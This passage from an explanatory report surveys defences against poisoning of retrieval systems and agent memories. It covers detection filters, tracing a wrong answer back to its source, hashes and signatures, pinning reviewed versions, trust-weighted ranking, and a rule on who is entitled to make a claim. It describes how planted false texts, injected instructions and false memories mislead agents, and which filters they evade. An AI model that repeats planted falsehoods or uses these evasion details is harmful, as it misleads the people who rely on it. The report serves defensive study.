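Sometimes the ranking failed as well, and then no threshold could help. In the hardest test, the planted text was a genuine passage of normal length with only the target fact changed. Of the tests described here, this one is the closest to a covert edit. On the general collection, the researchers' filter ranked these texts hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.518) and missed 95% of them, while the search step still retrieved 86% of them.

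TrustRAG's grouping stage worked better on the general collection, where the researchers ran its released code. Because each question still had five similar planted texts, the stage removed 98% of the planted texts even without the question, along with 12% of the genuine ones. But when the researchers had the search step choose five documents from the mixture and left the question in place, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions. The filter then removed every document for 84 of them, which blocked the false answer but did not supply the right one.

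The researchers' own version of ReliabilityRAG's document selection method let through 94% of the planted texts on the general collection and discarded 46% of the genuine ones. The test used five planted texts among ten candidates, far above the one-fifth limit in ReliabilityRAG's guarantee, so the result isn't a refutation. It does show what happens beyond that limit, when the largest consistent set of documents may be the planted one.

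Each of the study's results rests on only 40 questions and one search model. The researchers generated the planted texts in three of the four collections from templates, and they reimplemented most of the defences themselves. Another classifier using the same features as their filter worked well on the padded texts, so good ranking doesn't always come with a useless threshold. The finding about giveaways is better supported, because the giveaways also appeared in PoisonedRAG's own texts and in other groups' published evaluations.

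Kumar and Sahaym recommend that researchers report how often their planted texts contain the question and how the texts compare in length with genuine documents. They also want researchers to report what share of planted texts a filter misses and what share of genuine documents it blocks, both at the threshold an operator would use. In their view, a filter that catches every planted text but blocks more than half of the genuine documents does not count as a detector.

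### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some tools start from an answer that a user has reported as wrong. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such tool, RAGOrigin, which takes the question, the wrong answer and the document collection. It sorts the documents by similarity to the question and gives them to the model one batch at a time, to see which batches lead the model to repeat the wrong answer. It stops once enough batches have failed to produce that answer.

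RAGOrigin then scores each document it has covered on three things: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its content matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It averages the three scores, splits the documents into two groups, and returns the higher-scoring group as likely poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues report that RAGOrigin was highly accurate across 15 attacks and seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts. But Kumar and Sahaym checked texts from its released data and found the target question in all 500 planted texts and in none of the 9,500 genuine ones. This may have made the planted texts easier to identify, because two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure similarity to the question.

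The tool also depends on someone noticing the error and reporting it honestly. A person who asks an agent about a reporting deadline usually doesn't know the correct date, and may never find out that the agent's answer was wrong.

RAGOrigin returns whole documents, even when the only error in an encyclopedia article is one false number. Cui and Liu designed RAGCharacter to find the exact words. It records everything the model read for each answer. After a complaint, it hides suspicious phrases and runs the question again. If hiding a phrase makes the wrong answer disappear, that phrase is probably the cause, and an editor can correct it without deleting the rest of the passage. The cause is harder to isolate when several passages support the same wrong answer, because hiding a phrase in one of them may not change the answer.

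*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that checks for planted text before the model answers. It measures how strongly each word in the retrieved documents affects the model's readiness to begin an answer. If the same influential words recur across several documents, TRACE repeats the check using those words and raises an alarm if the pattern persists. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies with closed models don't normally give outsiders.

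With a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks on average across three small open models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. A more sensitive setting caught 95% to 100% of attacks on those models, and a stricter one cut false alarms to about 8%, but no single setting achieved both.

Chen and colleagues also tested 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. The false-alarm rate rose to 39%, and in most of these cases TRACE flagged the correct answer as suspicious. Several faithful summaries of the same statute could also trigger a false alarm. RobustRAG counts agreement between documents in an answer's favour, while TRACE counts it against the answer. Which approach is right depends on whether the documents are independent, and this is seldom clear from their text alone.

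### Which kinds of manipulation each method can catch

| Method | Covert edits | Injected instructions | Biased coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each document | Weak, because the page still looks genuine | Useful only if the filter looks for commands | No help, because each page can be accurate |
| Combining separate answers | Good if enough other passages have the correct version | Good while few passages contain the instruction | No help against a majority, and may remove dissent |
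| Grouping similar documents | Weak against a single altered page | Weak against one page, better against many copies | Can catch near-copies, but not varied articles |
| Tracing a wrong answer | Good once someone reports the error | Good if the effect on the answer is noticeable | Weak, because no single passage causes the slant |

These judgements are partly inference, because researchers mostly tested the methods by adding false texts or instructions to general collections. They measured short factual answers far more often than the balance of a policy summary. If planted text told an agent to leave out one objection, ReliabilityRAG might find no contradiction, and users might see no wrong answer to report.

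A detector for policy sources must also distinguish planted text from genuine corrections, and Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that they did not test this. When a legislature amends a law, the first accurate summary of the amendment contradicts all the older ones. If a system retrieved that summary alongside nine outdated pages, a vote would reject it by 9 to 1, even though nobody had planted anything.

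## Checking where a text came from and who changed it

A system that retrieves nine outdated summaries of a law and one accurate one could pick out the accurate one if it had the publisher and publication date of each. These details are part of a text's provenance, and an operator can check them without judging whether the text is true. That helps on subjects few people can judge, but it also means a false text can pass every provenance check.

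### Revision histories and permanent links

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia and many smaller encyclopedias, numbers every saved version of a page. A link containing that number opens the same version even after later edits. Finding out who made a particular change can still be slow when a page has a long history. Archiveteam's *Difference between revisions of "List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine"* compares a version from December 2025 with one from August 2026, and an investigator would have to open the 132 versions in between separately to trace a change to its editor.

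An agent that cites a numbered version of a page lets its user see the text the agent read. If the agent cites the ordinary link and an editor then corrects the page, the user will see the corrected text and may think the agent misread it.

A revision link proves that the site recorded a certain account saving a certain text at a certain time. It doesn't prove who controls the account, and the edits made for Portland Communications had revision histories like any others. The record also depends on the people who run the site. For example, Wikipedia's administrators can hide a version from the public, usually to protect someone's privacy or remove copyrighted text.

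AI companies can get some of this information in bulk from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service for large users. It supplies articles with their revision numbers, details of the latest editor, and a score for how likely other editors are to revert the latest change. A company could use the score to hold back versions that are likely to be reverted. But a well-sourced change by an experienced editor would probably get a low score, even if a client had paid for it.

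### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different result:

hash("within 72 hours") ≠ hash("within 73 hours")

A reviewer can record the SHA-256 hash of an approved page, and an agent can compare it with the hash of the copy it receives. If the hashes match, the agent has the text the reviewer approved, because nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash. A match doesn't show who wrote the text. The agent also has to get the recorded hash from somewhere the manipulator can't reach, because anyone who can change both the page and the hash can make them match.

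A digital signature adds an identity. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to sign the text, and anyone can check the result with the public key:

verify(public key, text, signature) = valid or invalid

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The text can still be false, one-sided or out of date. If the New York legislature had digitally signed both the June 2025 RAISE bill and the current statute, both signatures would be valid today.

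Search systems cut documents into passages, which creates a problem for both methods. The passage on the 24-hour rule has a different hash from the whole statute, so an agent can't check the passage against the statute's hash or signature. The system would have to check the document before cutting it up and record which document each passage came from.

Content credentials have the same problem with text. The main standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record to a file, stating who made it and how it has changed. It suits photographs and videos, which people usually pass on as whole files. When a search system copies one paragraph from a signed PDF, it does not copy the record.

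### "Official" labels and proof of ownership

Context Hub, the collection of programming guides that Mickey Shmueli tested with altered documents, let contributors label their own guides as official, so the label alone did not prove where a guide came from. LAP's audit criticised this and recommended that contributors prove they own the relevant domain instead.

A newer convention, the Open Knowledge Format, could have the same problem. It lets a site publish its whole knowledge base as one bundle of files, and its latest version puts provenance and citations in labelled fields at the top of each file, according to specification.website. An agent can easily find this information, but has to trust it without verification unless the publisher also signs the file.

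The official MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, checks ownership. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, a publisher can claim a server name based on its web domain. The publisher creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the domain's DNS records (the settings that direct traffic to a site) or in a file on the website, which only someone who controls the domain can do. To log in, the publisher signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key.

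A publisher can also use an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the server's name must then include the account's name. Only an organisation's owners on GitHub can now publish under its name. The registry used to accept any member, so a junior member could have overwritten the organisation's entries.

These checks prove that the publisher controlled the domain or account when it logged in, so someone who registers a domain that resembles a state agency's can pass them. The registry listed just over 23,700 servers in August 2026, by the software vendor StackOne's count. It stores only metadata, such as each server's name and where to find it, and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of what servers send to agents, so a verified publisher can still run a slanted policy database.

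### Fixing an agent to a reviewed version

An operator can review one version of a source and set the agent to use only that version. Software developers call this pinning. If somebody covertly edits the source after the review, a pinned agent won't receive the edit. Some packages in the MCP Registry can be pinned by a version tag, such as "1.0.0", or by a digest, which is a hash of the package. A publisher can move a tag to different content, but a digest identifies only one version.

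Pinning a server's software does not pin its data, so if the software looks up entries in a live database, the agent will receive whatever the database contains that day. To prevent this, the operator would also have to store a dated copy of the data with its own hash.

Pinning also preserves the reviewed version's mistakes. An agent pinned to a summary of the RAISE Act from summer 2025 would still send incident reports to the attorney general, and a hash check would not catch the error because the summary's hash would still match.

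### An archive that altered its snapshots

Wikipedia's editors often cite a saved copy of a web page in case the original disappears. One service they used was archive.today, which has no connection with the Internet Archive. In January 2026, archive.today attacked a small blog by running a script in its own visitors' browsers that flooded the blog with requests. Editors then began to debate whether to stop using the service (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*).

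On February 18, evidence emerged that archive.today's operator had also altered some of its saved pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the name of the blog's owner. According to Tom's Hardware, the altered pages were copies of another person's blog post, which the owner had referred to when writing about the attack. On February 20, the editors decided to stop using the service, remove links to it and eventually block new ones.

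English Wikipedia had almost 690,000 links to archive.today. The main objection was that many of the sources survived nowhere else. One editor also objected that the evidence concerned a single, unusual case and did not show that the operator had altered anything outside this feud. But if only archive.today had saved a page, editors could not tell whether the copy was intact. Links to copies of the altered pages on other archives helped document the tampering.

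DSHR's Blog (2020) warned that web archives are "Web sites like any other" and that readers can't trust them without checking. An archive that alters the historical record loses its purpose as a reference, according to heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

If editors had recorded a hash of each saved page when they cited it, they could have detected later changes, though the hash couldn't have restored the original. A public log can protect a whole series of records by including each record's hash in the next one:

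hash(n) = hash of [hash(n − 1) together with record n]

Altering an old record in the log changes every hash after it, so anyone who kept a recent hash will notice. The log does not help if the record was false when it was added, or if nobody outside the organisation keeps a copy of the hashes.

Independent copies may also become harder to find. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Internet Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *wayback machine*. Large publishers did so earlier because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the archive. A local newspaper may have published the only independent account of a hearing on a state AI bill.

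### Ranking texts by origin

A system that knows where its texts came from can rank those from trusted sources higher. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this in August 2026 on Aegis, software from Karunanidhi's own company that stores an agent's memories. These memories are notes from past conversations rather than reference articles, but Aegis also retrieves them mainly by their similarity to the question.

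The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers in long chat histories. For each question, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it. This added 360 false memories, or about 1.2% of the collection. The false memories reused the question's key words but contained no instructions, and nobody adjusted them to suit the search system. Aegis has a filter that caught 83% of injected instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of these 360 memories.

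Aegis retrieved 15 memories per question for Claude Sonnet 5 to answer from. Accuracy fell from 85% on the clean collection to 30% with the false memories added. A false memory ranked first for every question.

Karunanidhi then turned on the weighting by origin. Each memory has a label for the channel it came through. The false ones were labelled "untrusted", with a trust value of 0, and the genuine ones "internal", with a value of 0.7. The ranking score was

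score = (a × similarity) + (b × trust) + smaller terms

If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks an internal one when its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × b / a, where a is the weight on similarity and b is the weight on trust. Aegis shipped with a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, which set the threshold at 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so they still outranked the internal ones. Changing the weights to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35 raised the threshold to 0.544.

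| Collection | Accuracy, origin ignored | Accuracy, shipped weight | Accuracy, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 false memories added | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Same, with 18.7% of the collection harmless but untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true evidence untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The shipped weight made no measurable difference. The higher weight helped against the false memories, most of all when the collection also contained many harmless untrusted memories. But those never held the answer, so ranking them lower also removed clutter. When the true evidence was itself untrusted, the higher weight removed all of it from the results, and the model nearly always output some form of "I don't know."

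Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well in this kind of formula, because one strong enough to stop an attacker also shuts out all untrusted material. The exclusion wasn't quite complete in the main test, where false memories still took 8.8% of the retrieved places. But the last row of the table shows how much harm a strong preference for trusted sources can do.

The suggested alternative, which Karunanidhi did not test, is to limit how many places untrusted texts can take. The three false memories took three of the 15 places when origin was ignored, so a limit of three would have admitted them all. A lower limit would leave less room for genuine outside evidence.

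The results come from one memory system, but the same choice could arise with reference sources. If an operator trusts only government and company websites, an agent asked whether a company has kept its safety promises could end up in the situation shown in the last row, because much of the evidence would come from outsiders. The test also assumed that every label was correct, but a manipulator can imitate a respectable institution.

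A text's origin can also limit what the text is allowed to make an agent do. In an example from *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an invoice can supply the amount of a payment, but only the user can choose who receives it. Such limits help against injected instructions but not against a false statement in a summary.

### Rewriting suspicious sentences

PARSE scores each sentence in a suspicious document for how much it looks like an injected instruction, rewrites the high-scoring ones, and checks that the rewrite preserves the document's facts. It also records the scores, which an auditor can inspect. It doesn't rank sources by origin, although its full name includes "provenance-aware".

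Pai (2026) tested the PARSE defence on 122 tasks that used extracts from real documents, including 25 US federal regulations. Injected instructions succeeded in 25.4% of tasks without a defence and 15.6% with PARSE. For the regulations alone, successes fell from six to four. The overall difference could be due to chance, because its p-value of 0.014 didn't meet the stricter threshold of 0.0071 that Pai set for comparing seven defences at once. The agent also completed fewer tasks properly with PARSE (86.9%, down from 91.8%).

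PARSE is designed to preserve facts, so it will preserve false ones too. Pai warns that an instruction disguised as a fact would also survive rewriting, and did not test PARSE against attackers who know how it works. Rewriting also changes the document's hash and invalidates its signature. An operator who used PARSE on a statute would need to keep the original so that users could check the wording.

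### Who may speak and who is right

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) argue in *Standing, Not Truth* that a system should also check whether a publisher is entitled to make a particular claim. They call this entitlement "standing" and treat it as separate from whether the claim is true.

In a set of experiments, an AI agent chose between two software packages. The publisher of one had falsely written in its package's description that the other was no longer maintained. The publisher used its own name and gave the agent no instructions, so a check on the text's origin would have found nothing wrong.

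Without a defence, the agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 tests. A valid signature reduced this only to 69, and in 36 replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description with its publisher's name made no difference. A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the number to 51. Across 13 other models, the false claim succeeded in between 0% and 88% of tests.

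Louck and colleagues propose a simple rule:

allow a claim if the speaker is its subject, or if the platform has named the speaker as an authority on that kind of claim

A language model identifies whom each claim is about, and the system then deletes any sentence that breaks the rule, without needing to judge whether the sentence is true. This stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked on two models, and changed none of 348 choices between genuine packages. On the 13 other models, deleting the sentence stopped about nine in ten of the previously successful attacks.

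The rule suits policy questions that have an official answer. For example, the New York legislature has the authority to state the RAISE Act's reporting deadline. A trade association can argue that the deadline is too short, but it can't announce a different one.

The rule works much less well for questions about conduct, because it lets publishers say anything about themselves. It would admit a company's claim that it has never skipped a safety test and delete a researcher's accurate report that it skipped one. Louck and colleagues recognise a similar danger with software, where the rule could delete a true warning about a security flaw. Their remedy is to have the platform name recognised security teams as authorities. For AI companies, somebody would have to decide which auditors, journalists and researchers count as authorities, and the companies would have an interest in that decision.

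### Slow reviews and strict source lists

Pinned and reviewed sources fall behind while a new version waits for approval. If an entry needs c updates a year and each one waits D days, then

share of the year out of date = c × D / 365

The study of hoax articles on Wikipedia gives a rough idea of what the wait achieves. The table combines the study's detection figures with an imaginary policy entry that needs four updates a year.

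| Wait before a new version is accepted | Hoaxes still undetected | Share of the year the entry is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8% | 1% |
| 1 week | 6% | 8% |
| 1 month | 4% | 33% |

Most of the benefit of delaying a new version comes early, while the downside grows every day. The exact percentages won't apply to policy databases, because the hoaxes were whole articles on a site with many volunteers. If nobody examines the new version during the delay, the source becomes less current without becoming safer.

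An operator could base the wait on the source of a change, so that one matching the official text of a law goes through within a day and one that rests on a secondary source takes longer. The operator could also give the agent the reviewed version with a note that a newer one is pending, so that the agent can warn its user and link to the statute. But if anyone can submit changes, a manipulator could keep every entry permanently "pending" by repeatedly submitting junk changes.

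Accepting material only from an approved list of sources takes less work than reviewing every change. The list will probably include legislatures, agencies, companies and large news organisations, and leave out former employees' blogs, independent researchers and community wikis, even though these might be the first to report a missed safety test. An agent limited to such a list could give a company's own account of its record and little else, which would bias its coverage even if nobody had planted anything.

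Official publishers can also take material down. One Wikipedia editor who opposed the decision on archive.today pointed to the US government's removal of online resources in 2025. So an operator who relies on official pages still needs independent copies.

Using a single list for every question is probably a mistake. An operator could use a strict list for questions that a statute settles and a broader one for questions about conduct. When the agent uses the broader list, it should name who made each claim so that the user can look into it. Experiments by Louck and colleagues suggest that a name alone won't make the agent itself more sceptical.
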